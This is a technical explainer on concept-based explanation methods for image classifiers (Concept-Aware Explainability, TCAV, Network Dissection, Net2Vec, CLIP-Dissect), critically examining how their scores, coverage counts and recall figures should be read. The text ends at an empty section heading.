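# Concept-level explanation reports for comparing and auditing image classifiers

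## What is a concept-level explanation report?

A concept-level explanation report is a ranked list of things a person can recognise in an image, such as objects, textures or colours, each with a score for how strongly a trained image classifier appears to respond to it. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed set, such as "beach" or "kitchen". Most image classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given picture got a given label. A concept report is meant to describe part of the network's computation in words.

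Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural (2025), in *A Concept-Aware Explainability Method for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a pair of such reports for one photograph of a beach. The two classifiers are a ResNet18 and a VGG16, both standard network designs. Both learned to recognise scenes from Places365, a collection of 1.8 million training photographs in 365 classes. The method, Concept-Aware Explainability, produced these top three concepts:

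| Rank | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sand 85% | sand 65% |
| 2 | sea 70% | sea 45% |
| 3 | water 65% | water 45% |

The percentages are, roughly, the share of each network's most active detectors that the method had already linked to the concept. It isn't obvious that such a share supports the inference that both networks chose "beach" for sensible reasons, that ResNet18 relies on the sand more heavily than VGG16 does, or that ResNet18 is the better choice of the two. Gurkan and colleagues conclude from reports like these that the models identify correct concepts while making their decisions. That may be right, but it isn't obvious that the percentages support this conclusion either.

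Accuracy figures also would not show whether a classifier uses the sand, because two classifiers can label the same number of test photographs correctly even if only one of them uses it.

### What goes into a report

A convolutional network, such as ResNet18 or VGG16, computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The units of a convolutional layer are filters. Each filter passes over the whole image and outputs a map of how strongly it responds at each place. These outputs are called activations. Averaging a filter's map gives one number, so a layer of 512 filters (the size of the last convolutional layer in both networks) turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute one output per class, and the class with the highest output becomes the label.

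A network's filters have no names, so an analyst links them to words by running a probe dataset through the network and recording the activations. A probe dataset is a collection of images, usually with the concepts already marked, and it need not be the data used to train the network. Gurkan and colleagues used Broden, which has more than 60,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts. They kept only object concepts with at least 100 usable examples, which left 32,313 images and 200 concepts.

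A report can explain single predictions, as the beach pair does, or describe a whole class or a whole classifier. For the class "chain saw", one method finds the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For whole classifiers, Gurkan and colleagues counted which concepts activate the most filters. The top five were bird, dog, cow, sheep and horse for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of mostly object photographs, and pool table, train, bird, bridge and airplane for a ResNet18 trained on Places365.

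A class-level report summarizes many images, so it can miss those where a different concept matters most and the classifier is less accurate. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, found that peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the "lemon" images they examined. In some of the others, the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, and the classifier was right on only 40% of those images.

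### Heatmaps and concept reports

The older kind of explanation is the heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it affects the class output. Researchers often say that a heatmap shows where the model looks, while a concept report shows what it responds to there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The heatmap highlights part of the picture but doesn't show what about that part led to the label. The top two concepts for the same picture are dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear when they clear snow. This explains the mistake much more satisfyingly, but people named the concepts after looking at image crops that activate each one, and they could have chosen names that make a neat but inaccurate story.

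There is some evidence that people can't reliably tell from heatmaps what a model is using. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others, so a network could learn to use the caption, the picture or both. The researchers tested which each network used by removing the captions and checking whether its accuracy dropped. They then showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption each were to the model. The heatmaps led people to the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

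Whether concept reports do better than heatmaps depends on the task. In the *CRAFT* study, participants saw a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output on new images. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. On a bias-detection task with huskies and wolves, concept reports scored 1.53 and the best heatmap method scored 1.34. On a task with leaves, the scores were 1.15 and 1.13. On confusing cases of red foxes and kit foxes, no method beat the baseline, and concept reports scored 0.87, which is worse than no explanation. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) describes a similar limit for heatmaps, which helped users find biases in simple settings but not in complex ones.

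### Where the concepts come from

The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy". It also cites a narrower definition that requires a concept to be important for the model's decision. The broad definition seems preferable for reading reports, since a report is supposed to find out which concepts are important, and the narrow definition assumes that all of them are.

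One way to get concepts is to write a list and collect labelled examples, as in the beach reports. The analyst can then apply the same list to any number of classifiers, but a concept missing from the list can never appear in a report. Gurkan and colleagues encountered this problem with a photograph of an alligator lizard. Their list has no reptiles, so the report contained other concepts instead, mostly things that tend to be white.

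The alternative is to discover concepts in the activations. Fel and colleagues do this in *CRAFT* by collecting the images that a classifier assigns to one class, cutting them into crops and recording the activations of each crop in one layer. This gives a table A with a row for each crop and a column for each filter. The method then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

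A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a direction (a pattern of activations across the filters) and a candidate concept. Each row of U holds the coefficients for one crop, which are the amounts of each pattern in that crop. Suppose a layer has three filters and W has two rows, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). A crop with activations (6, 5, 4) is then 3 times the first pattern plus 2 times the second, so its row in U is (3, 2). To name the first pattern, a person looks at the crops with the largest coefficients for it and might see that they all show sand.

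Many pairs U and W would fit about equally well, so each method adds a constraint. Fel and colleagues, in their 2023 framework, show that the main discovery methods solve this same problem and differ only in that choice:

- k-means clustering allows one concept per crop
- principal component analysis (PCA) makes the directions perpendicular to each other
- non-negative matrix factorisation, which *CRAFT* uses, forbids negative numbers
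- sparse autoencoders allow only a few non-zero coefficients per crop

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the idea to some networks that work with named concepts from the start, so the two routes are mathematically closer than they look.

The constraint affects what a report can contain. PCA finds directions along which the activations vary. A dog's head that is visible in every photograph of a dog adds little variation, so PCA may miss it entirely. In the 2023 comparison, PCA reconstructed a ResNet50's activations most accurately, with a relative error of 0.54 against 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. Fel and colleagues still recommend non-negative factorisation, because it did reasonably well on every measure they tried and people find its concepts easier to interpret.

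### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

An analyst who can name a concept can fit a direction for it instead of having to discover one. Kim and colleagues collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network, record the activations in one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to this linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to find that "arms" matter to the class "dumbbell".

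The CAV leads to a measure of sensitivity. Let a be the activations of an image x in the chosen layer, h the function that computes the class output from them, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1. Then

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the class output rises as each activation rises, and the product with v gives the rate of change in the direction of the concept. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the output for "zebra". The TCAV score (short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the share of a class's images for which this holds:

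TCAV score = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

Here is an invented example with five photographs of zebras and two concepts.

| Concept | S(x) for the five photographs | TCAV score | Mean of S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.02, −0.9 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.06 |
| grass | 5, 4, 3, −0.1, −0.1 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2.36 |

Stripes rank above grass, even though the output is far more sensitive to grass on average, because the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. Kim and colleagues point out that one could use the magnitudes instead. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, describe the score as an average of yes-or-no votes, which makes it unstable when sensitivities are close to zero, like the 0.02 in the table.

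### Association, sensitivity and contribution

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction. This is a useful start, but "uses" still covers two different quantities. Suppose a network computes its "beach" output as 1 × sand + 5 × parasol + 0 × sky, and a photograph shows a lot of sky and sand but no parasol.

| Concept | Response to the photograph | Change in "beach" per extra unit | Contribution to "beach" |
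|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| sand | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| parasol | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Each column has a different winner, and each column could be the basis of a report.

Association is how strongly some part of the network responds when a concept is present. The beach percentages in Concept-Aware Explainability measure association. The method links filters to concepts through average activations, without changing anything to see how the "beach" output responds. Gurkan and colleagues instead explicitly assume that high activations have a large impact on the prediction. This assumption is reasonable but can fail. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn, where grass may account for a good part of the activations without being crucial to the label.

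Sensitivity is how much the output would change if there were slightly more of the concept. TCAV measures at least the direction of this change. The output can be highly sensitive to a concept that the photograph doesn't contain, such as the parasol, so sensitivity is a poor guide to what produced that output.

A concept's contribution is how much of the classifier's output it accounts for in a given image. A common estimate multiplies the gradient by the amount of the concept present. *ConceptM³oE* (2026) does this for a classifier of tissue images, and notes that the result is a linear approximation that does not measure the effect of removing the concept. *CE-FAM* (2025) comes closer to measuring removal by masking parts of the network's activations and recording how far the class score falls. Contributions can also be negative. In *CE-FAM*, "yellow", a trait of the goldfinch, counts heavily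 against the label "indigo bunting". *FaCT* (2025) avoids the approximation by using a network built so that its class output is a sum of concept contributions.

When the output is a plain weighted sum, as in the beach table, multiplying and removing give the same answer. In most networks, the output is a weighted sum only of the values at the last step before it, so at earlier steps the two answers can differ.

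It is less clear how often the distinction changes a real report. In *FaCT*, image maps of where a concept is active and of where it contributes looked the same. But the distinction can affect rankings. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranked a vision model's internal features by sensitivity alone and then by sensitivity weighted by activation, and the two orders differed substantially.

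## How is a ranked report computed from a trained classifier?

Concept-Aware Explainability, the method behind the two beach reports, first measures how strongly each filter in the classifier responds to each concept on a fixed list. It does this once per classifier. For each new photograph, it then runs the photograph through the classifier, picks out the most active filters and counts how many of them it has linked to each concept. The method computes its reports by averaging, sorting and counting, without changing the classifier or training a second network.

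### Scoring filters for concepts

The first phase needs photographs whose pixels are already labeled by concept. Gurkan and colleagues took theirs from Broden, with label maps of 112 × 112 pixels, and ignored any region smaller than 50 pixels. They applied the same 200 object concepts to four classifiers, a ResNet18 and a VGG16 trained on Places365 and another of each trained on ImageNet. Only 580 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes match or relate to a concept on the list, so the list suits the Places365 pair better.

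To score one filter for one concept, such as sand, the method does the following:

1. Run a photograph that contains sand through the classifier and take the filter's map from the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the label map and discard everything outside the sand.
3. Average the activations that remain. This average is the detection score, d.
4. Repeat for every photograph that contains sand, and take the mean and variance of the detection scores.

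For K photographs x₁ to x_K that contain the concept, the last step is

μ = (1/K) Σ d(xᵢ)

σ² = (1/K) Σ (d(xᵢ) − μ)²

If the detection scores in three photographs are 5, 3 and 1, the mean μ is 3 and the variance σ² is 8/3, or about 2.7. Gurkan and colleagues interpret a high mean as a strong association and a high variance as a sign that the filter responds erratically to the concept, but only the mean affects the report.

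The enlargement in step 2 makes the scores for small objects imprecise. For a standard 224 × 224 photograph, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 outputs maps of only 7 × 7 values. Each value covers 16 × 16 = 256 pixels of the label map, about five times the area of the smallest regions that the method accepts. The score for a small lamp therefore partly reflects whatever is next to it. Because activation can spread to neighbouring concepts, Gurkan and colleagues tried removing weak activations before choosing a photograph's most active filters, but they saw only a slight improvement and left the step out. That test concerned the second phase, so it doesn't show how much the spread affects the mean scores.

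### From mean scores to a report

With 200 concepts and 512 filters, the first phase produces a table of 102,400 means. The method ranks the filters for each concept from highest mean to lowest, and ranks the concepts for each filter the same way. It keeps the first 30 entries of each ranking.

Gurkan and colleagues chose the number 30 by experiment on the ResNet18 trained on Places365. For each concept, they took the 100 images with the highest total activation. They compared the total activation of each image's most active filters with that of the same number of filters from the concept's list. In the examples that fit best, the total for the concept's filters levelled off at around 30 filters. This is fairly weak support for the cutoff, because their graphs stop at 30 filters and can't show whether the total would have kept rising. They also used 30 as the number of concepts per filter,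 without testing that separately.

To explain a new photograph, the method takes these steps:

1. Add up all the activations in each filter's map.
2. Select the 20 filters with the highest totals.
3. Go through the 30 concepts on each selected filter's list, and add one to a concept's score if the filter is also on that concept's list.
4. Sort the concepts by score and drop those with a score of zero.

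The photograph needs no marked regions, since the method only looks up associations that it has already computed.

A small invented case shows the whole procedure. There are four filters and three concepts, with these mean scores:

| Concept | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| sea | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

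Keep two entries per list instead of 30. The list for sand is then filters 1 and 3, the list for sea is filters 2 and 1, and the list for car is filters 4 and 2. In the other direction, filter 1 keeps sand and sea, and filter 2 keeps sea and car. Now suppose that filters 1 and 2 are the two most active filters on a photograph. Filter 1 adds one to sand and one to sea. Filter 2 adds one to sea and one to car. The report is:

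| Concept | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| sea | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| sand | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| car | 1 of 2 | 50% |

Sand and car tie, although sand's point comes from a filter whose mean for sand is 0.9 and car's comes from a filter whose mean for car is only 0.3. Filter 2 is on car's list because the list must have two entries and only filter 4 responds strongly to cars. Adding the means instead of counting would give sea 1.5, sand 0.9 and car 0.3. The count also doesn't depend on how active each filter is on the photograph, so the most active filter and the twentieth most active have the same weight.

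The cut at 30 is a threshold on ranks, although Gurkan and colleagues present the absence of thresholds on activations as an advantage of their method. A rank can be high even when the response is weak.

### What 85% means

The rule in step 3 adds at most one point per selected filter, so a concept can get at most 20 points. The 108 percentages in Gurkan and colleagues' example reports are all multiples of 5, which is what a count out of 20 would give. On this reading, ResNet18's "sand 85%" means that 17 of its 20 most active filters are on the list for sand, and VGG16's 65% means 13 of 20. The score is neither the probability that the photograph contains sand nor sand's share of the decision. The percentages in a report can add up to far more than 100 because one filter can add a point to up to 30 concepts.

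A concept can score points by chance. Each concept's list contains 30 of the 512 filters, so if the 20 selected filters were drawn at random, a concept would score about 20 × 30/512 ≈ 1.2 points on average, or 6%. A score of 85% is far above this. But with 200 concepts, about five would reach 20% or more from a random draw. For a photograph of a hen that ResNet18 misclassified, the top three concepts were grass, fence and bannister, each with 20%. Grass and fence are in the picture, but a score of 20% is weak evidence that the filters detected them.

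The scale is also coarse. Each filter counts for 5 percentage points, so the 200 concepts share 21 possible scores and ties are common. For instance, sea and water both score 45% for VGG16 in the beach example.

Gurkan and colleagues base the number 20 on *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), in which Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed filters from a VGG16 trained on Places365 by setting their outputs to zero. In one test, the network had to tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The intact network was 81.4% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 77.7% when the researchers kept only the 20 most important of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, and to 53.5% when they removed only those 20.

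This supports the idea that the network relies mostly on a few filters to recognize a class, but Bau and colleagues chose their 20 filters by removing each filter in turn and ranking the filters by how much accuracy the network lost on that class. Gurkan and colleagues select the filters that are most active on one photograph, which may be different filters. The 20 filters are also enough only for the yes-or-no question of whether a photograph shows a ski resort. With only the ski resort filters left in the layer, accuracy over all 365 classes dropped from 53.3% to 2.1%.

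### Network Dissection

The idea of labelling single filters with the help of marked images comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, who also assembled Broden. Their method treats a filter as if its job were to outline a concept. For each filter, it finds the activation level that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of places across the whole dataset. Every place above that level counts as "on". The method then compares the "on" areas with the marked regions for each concept and computes their intersection over union (IoU):

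IoU = (pixels that are on and belong to the concept) / (pixels that are on or belong to the concept)

Suppose a filter is on at 600 pixels, sand covers 1,000 pixels, and the two overlap at 400 pixels. The union has 600 + 1,000 − 400 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 400/1,200, or about 0.33. A filter counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest IoU.

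A threshold of 0.04 is low, but the formula lowers the score both when the filter is inactive where there is sand and when it is active where there is none. The mean detection score counts only activations inside the sand, so a filter that is active everywhere would still score well for sand.

Bau and colleagues asked people to judge their automatic labels for filters in AlexNet, an older network. They looked at the filters for which raters agreed with a description that another person had written. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these filters, and a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, which mostly responds to simple colours and textures, the figures were 37% and 82%.

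The researchers also tested whether single filters are the right things to label. They applied a random rotation to the 256 filters of a layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network with a matching correction afterwards would give exactly the same outputs. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas the mixtures should have been about as easy to label as the original filters if concepts were spread evenly over all directions. This is good evidence that some filters align with human concepts more closely than chance would explain, but it doesn't show that one filter is enough to represent a concept.

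### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that one filter usually isn't enough. For each concept, their method learns a weight for every filter in a layer and predicts the concept's region from the weighted combination of "on" areas:

M = s(w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_F b_F)

Here b₁ is 1 where the first filter is on and 0 elsewhere, w₁ is its weight, F is the number of filters, and s is a function that turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights come from training on marked regions in Broden. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts at outlining the concept, and for 88% at telling whether an image contains it. Many of the exceptions were concepts with very few training examples, where the weights fitted noise.

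The number of filters a concept needs depends on the concept and the task. For outlining a concept, performance peaked at about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) adopts the figure for objects in one of its baselines, a 16-filter version of Net2Vec. For recognising whether a concept is present, performance stopped improving by about 50 filters for most categories. A list of 30 filters per object concept is therefore plausible.

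A single filter can also respond to several concepts. One AlexNet filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so labelling it with only one of these animals would be misleading. This supports the decision by Gurkan and colleagues to let a filter have several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi's results also support Gurkan and colleagues' complaint about thresholds, because the best single filter for a concept often had no "on" area in images that contained that concept.

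However, Net2Vec learns a weight for each filter for a given concept, which can be close to zero or negative, while Concept-Aware Explainability gives every filter on a concept's list the same weight. Equal weighting is simpler and avoids a training step that can overfit, but it means filter 2's weak response to cars counts as much as filter 4's strong one.

### CLIP-Dissect

Both earlier methods need images with marked regions, which are expensive to make. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, remove this requirement with the help of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and an image and a text that fit together get similar lists. CLIP-Dissect labels a filter in three steps:

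1. Use CLIP to score how well each word in a vocabulary fits each probe image.
2. Record the filter's average activation on each probe image.
3. Choose the word whose pattern of scores across the images best matches the filter's pattern of activations.

The vocabulary can be any list of words, and Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English ones. The probe images need no labels. The method labeled five layers of a ResNet50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

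The definition of "best matches" in step 3 matters a great deal. A simple option is cosine similarity, which compares the two patterns over all images. Oikarinen and Weng prefer SoftWPMI, which uses only the 100 images that most activate the filter. It gives a higher score to a word that CLIP rates as likely for these images and less likely for the images that activate other filters.

Oikarinen and Weng compared the options on the final layer of a ResNet50, where each unit's correct label is known. For example, the unit that computes the output for "sea lion" should get the label "sea lion". Averaged over four sets of probe images, SoftWPMI found the exact label for 77% of the units and cosine similarity found it for 10%. They ran a similar test on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, using the 267 classes whose names are in Broden. CLIP-Dissect labeled 58% of them correctly and Network Dissection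 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's labels for the images.

CLIP-Dissect averages each filter's map, which discards the location of the response. As a result, it confuses a property with the objects that tend to have it. It labelled one early filter "zebra" when the filter probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when "blue" would probably have been better. Gurkan and colleagues object on principle to using CLIP as a second network, because its own workings are hard to interpret. Their concern is reasonable, since any mistake CLIP makes can end up in the labels. But marked regions also contain mistakes, and Gurkan and colleagues report occasional labelling errors and many very small patches in their images.

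### Coverage and correctness

Gurkan and colleagues compare the coverage of their method with that of its predecessors by counting how many of the 200 concepts each method links to at least one filter, and how many of the 512 filters it links to at least one concept. They also test a version of their method that, like Network Dissection, allows only one concept per filter.

| Method | Concepts linked, ResNet18-Places365 | Concepts linked, range over four classifiers | Filters linked, ResNet18-Places365 |
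|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 29 | 24–29 | 481 |
| Net2Vec | 41 | 41–57 | 191 |
| CLIP-Dissect, cosine | 111 | 92–111 | 512 |
| CLIP-Dissect, SoftWPMI | 169 | 159–170 | 512 |
| Concept-Aware Explainability, one concept per filter | 108 | 80–140 | 512 |
| Concept-Aware Explainability | 200 | 199–200 | 512 |

Gurkan and colleagues describe this as superior performance. Coverage matters in one respect, because a concept without a filter cannot appear in a report. With Network Dissection's labels, only 29 concepts were available for a report on the ResNet18.

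The method assigns concepts to all 512 filters because it sorts 200 concepts for each filter and keeps the top 30, whatever their scores. A filter gets 30 concepts even if it responds to none of them in particular, so an untrained network or a table of random numbers would also produce a result of 512 out of 512.

Near-complete coverage of the concepts is almost as automatic. Each of the 512 filters has 30 places, which makes 15,360 places for 200 concepts. A concept is left out only if it ranks below thirtieth for every filter, which would practically never happen if the rankings were random. Gurkan and colleagues also report that 30–40% of the concepts found by CLIP-Dissect with SoftWPMI have only one filter, whereas nearly all of theirs have several. This is also unsurprising, because their method keeps 30 filters for each concept.

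The restricted version gives a fairer comparison, but there too a high count needn't mean good labels. Suppose someone gave each of the 512 filters one of the 200 concepts at random. The expected number of different concepts would be

200 × (1 − (199/200)⁵¹²) ≈ 185

That is more than any one-label method in the table achieves. Network Dissection's count is low partly because it requires an IoU of 0.04, which random labels would rarely meet. Oikarinen and Weng also proposed a requirement for CLIP-Dissect, a minimum similarity score based on human ratings of its labels. By this standard, only 69.7% of the units in a ResNet18 trained on Places365 are interpretable. The 512 filters in the coverage table were counted without this requirement.

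So the coverage results show that Concept-Aware Explainability can output almost any concept on its list, but they aren't evidence that it links the right concepts to the right filters. A test on units with known labels, like the one for CLIP-Dissect, would be much more informative.

### Whether the mean score favours the right concept

There is some indirect evidence about correctness from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, who tested 18 ways to score how well a concept describes a unit. They start with a simple example. Six photographs show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active only on the pets. Suppose its activation is 1 for a pet and 0 otherwise. The scores are then:

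| Candidate concept | Mean activation on images with the concept | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" is the best description by IoU. The mean activation can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because it doesn't fall when a concept leaves out some of the images that activate the unit. In this example, the mean equals what Oikarinen and colleagues call precision, the share of the concept's images that activate the unit.

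Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a general test. They took units with a known or best-fitting concept, deleted half of the concept's labels at random and checked whether the score fell, as it should for a worse description. IoU fell for 94% of units, correlation for 99% and precision for only 46%. Mean activation difference, which is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it, fell for 60%. In a second test, they doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones, and all four measures fell for more than 99% of units.

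The mean detection score isn't one of the 18 measures, but it closely resembles the first half of the mean activation difference. It leaves out the average over images without the concept, which is nearly the same for all rare concepts and so has little effect on how they rank for a given filter. Concept-Aware Explainability therefore probably also tends to give a filter a label that is too specific, or fails to distinguish a specific label from a general one.

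How much this matters in practice is less clear. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how consistently each measure scores correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect result. Correlation got 0.88, IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and the mean activation difference 0.70, so precision did almost as well as IoU despite failing the deletion test. The problem is likely to be worse when concepts are nested, as in the list Gurkan and colleagues use, which has "animal" alongside "horse", "cow" and "dog". Their ResNet18 report for a rodeo arena has horse at 80%, cow at 60% and animal at 60%. We can't tell from these scores whether the filters respond to horses or to large animals in general.

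### Known failures

A concept that is absent from an image can score high because it resembles one that is present, even when neither contains the other. For a photograph of a street where the only vehicles are cars, ResNet18's report has truck at 75%, van at 70% and car at 60%. The lists for these three concepts share between 70% and 90% of their filters, so activating the filters for one usually raises the scores of all three. A smaller overlap can also raise the score of an absent concept. "Bird" and "airplane" share 8 of their 30 filters in the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and for a black stork in flight, the report has bird at 50% and airplane at 40%, or 8 of 20. Gurkan and colleagues think the outspread wings activated most of the shared filters. They recommend that users look for overlapping lists in advance and merge concepts that are nearly synonymous.

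They also list four kinds of photograph for which the reports fail:

- **Few concepts.** Photographs of an ocean and a goldfinch contain only a couple of concepts from the list. The method still selects 20 filters, and these filters add points to other concepts. A longer report therefore contains many wrong entries, although their scores may be lower.
- **Concepts that often occur together.** The report for a farm includes horse or cow, and the report for a medicine chest includes bathtub, washer or dishwasher. If most of the probe photographs with horses also show a farmyard, filters that respond to farmyards can end up on the list for horse.
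- **Missing concepts.** Their example is the alligator lizard.
- **Clutter.** A landfill contains many small objects, and the method can't identify them properly.

Gurkan and colleagues suggest adapting the report's length to the photograph and using a longer list that includes parts, colours and textures. They also suggest dividing the test photograph into segments and comparing each one with the lists of filters. This might help with clutter, but they haven't tested it.

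A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. Gurkan and colleagues say that a report is meant to show what the model treats as present in the picture, so an incorrect concept can be as informative as a correct one. This is sensible in principle, since an auditor would want to know if a classifier responds to an empty farm as if it contained horses. But "horse" could also appear because the probe photographs of horses show farmyards, in which case the mistake is in the list of filters and the classifier may be fine. Both cases produce the same entry in the report, and telling them apart requires a separate test, such as one using photographs of horses away from farms.

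## What do reports built on one shared concept list show about two classifiers?

If an analyst scores two classifiers against the same concept list, both reports use the same words, but their percentages may not be directly comparable. In the beach example, ResNet18 has 85% for sand and VGG16 has 65%, which doesn't necessarily mean that ResNet18 has learned sand better, because its percentages seem to run higher in general. Gurkan and colleagues print reports from both designs for 18 photographs, and ResNet18's top concept has the higher percentage in 15 of them. This includes 7 of the 9 ImageNet photographs, yet in a larger test on ImageNet photographs, VGG16's reports contained slightly more correct concepts. One possible reason for ResNet18's higher percentages is that the researchers chose the cutoff of 30 filters by experimenting on a ResNet18.

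A better comparison checks each report against what is in the picture. Gurkan and colleagues do this in three ways for their four networks.

### Correct concepts and report recall

The simplest measure is the number of correct concepts in a report. Gurkan and colleagues tested the two networks trained on Places365 with 365 photographs from that dataset, one per class. They tested the ImageNet networks with 898 ImageNet photographs, leaving out classes that the concept list doesn't cover, such as insects and fish. Each report listed the ten highest-scoring concepts. The photographs have no concept labels, so people judged which of the ten were in each picture.

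The resulting counts can't compare training datasets, as Gurkan and colleagues point out, because ImageNet photographs contain fewer concepts. A photograph with two listed objects can't give more than two correct entries. They therefore also tested all four networks on the same Broden images, 973 with 7 labelled concepts each and 883 with 10, and measured report recall:

report recall = (concepts in both the image and the report) / (concepts in the image)

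The report has as many entries as the image has concepts, so recall equals the share of entries that are correct. If an image has 7 concepts and the report includes 2 of them, both are 2/7, or 29%.

| Measure | ResNet18-Places365 | VGG16-Places365 | ResNet18-ImageNet | VGG16-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts out of 10 | 3.6 | 3.16 | 1.5 | 1.56 |
| Report recall, 7 concepts | 25.4% | 22.8% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
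| Report recall, 10 concepts | 26% | 26% | 17.3% | 20% |

These figures are fairly low. Even for the best networks, only about 2.6 of the 10 entries match the labels on the 10-concept images.

The recall figures are still well above chance. A random report of 7 different concepts from a list of 200 includes any given concept with probability 7/200, so its expected recall is 3.5%, and for 10 concepts it is 5%. The ResNet18 trained on Places365 has nearly the same recall on the 7-concept and 10-concept images, which is about 7 times chance with 7 concepts and about 5 times with 10.

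Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, though. Some concepts have far more examples in Broden than others, so a report that listed the same seven common concepts for every image could do much better than 3.5%. Its expected recall would be the average, across the seven concepts, of the share of test images containing each one. If that average were about a quarter, the fixed report would match the best network. This seems possible for scenes with many objects, but Gurkan and colleagues don't report this average.

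### Which differences hold up

The networks trained on Places365 have recall 5.3 to 8.7 percentage points higher than those trained on ImageNet, across both designs and both sets of images. Neither design has consistently higher recall. With Places365 training, ResNet18 leads VGG16 by 2.6 points on the 7-concept images and ties with it on the others. With ImageNet training, VGG16 leads by 0.2 and 2.7 points on the two sets.

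Gurkan and colleagues give no intervals for these figures. If the gap between two networks' recall varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap over 973 images has a standard error of about 0.6 points (20/√973). A gap of 2.6 points would then probably not be due to the choice of images, while a gap of 0.2 easily could be.

A bigger problem is that each combination of design and dataset has only one trained network. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order, so two ResNet18s trained on the same photographs end up different. If five such ResNet18s had recalls between 22% and 27%, a gap of 2.6 points between one ResNet18 and one VGG16 would be very weak evidence of a difference between the two designs. Nobody has measured this spread for these networks, so the data don't support the claim that either design learns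 more concepts.

The advantage of the Places365 networks is larger and appears for both designs, so it is less likely to be an accident of training. But it doesn't show that these networks have learned more, because the concept list and the test images both come from Broden, whose images are mostly scenes, and the list leaves out many of ImageNet's classes. An ImageNet network might distinguish many breeds of dog, but its report could list only "dog". Gurkan and colleagues mention an inadequate list as one possible explanation, along with ImageNet's focus on particular objects. The results show only that reports on these two Places365 networks match the labels of objects in scenes better than reports on these two ImageNet networks do.

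Recall also depends on both the classifier and the explanation method, so a low figure may come from wrongly linked filters rather than from the network. Coverage counts show that the choice of method can change how networks rank. Net2Vec links 57 concepts to the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the most of the four networks. The version of Concept-Aware Explainability with one concept per filter links 80 concepts to that ResNet18, the fewest of the four.

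A study that could settle these questions would need several changes:

- train each combination of design and dataset at least five times, and compare the gaps between combinations with the spread within each one
- draw the concepts and test images equally from both training datasets
- compute intervals by resampling both the images and the training runs
- report the recall of an untrained network and of a fixed list of common concepts
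- repeat the comparison with a second explanation method

### Differences on single concepts

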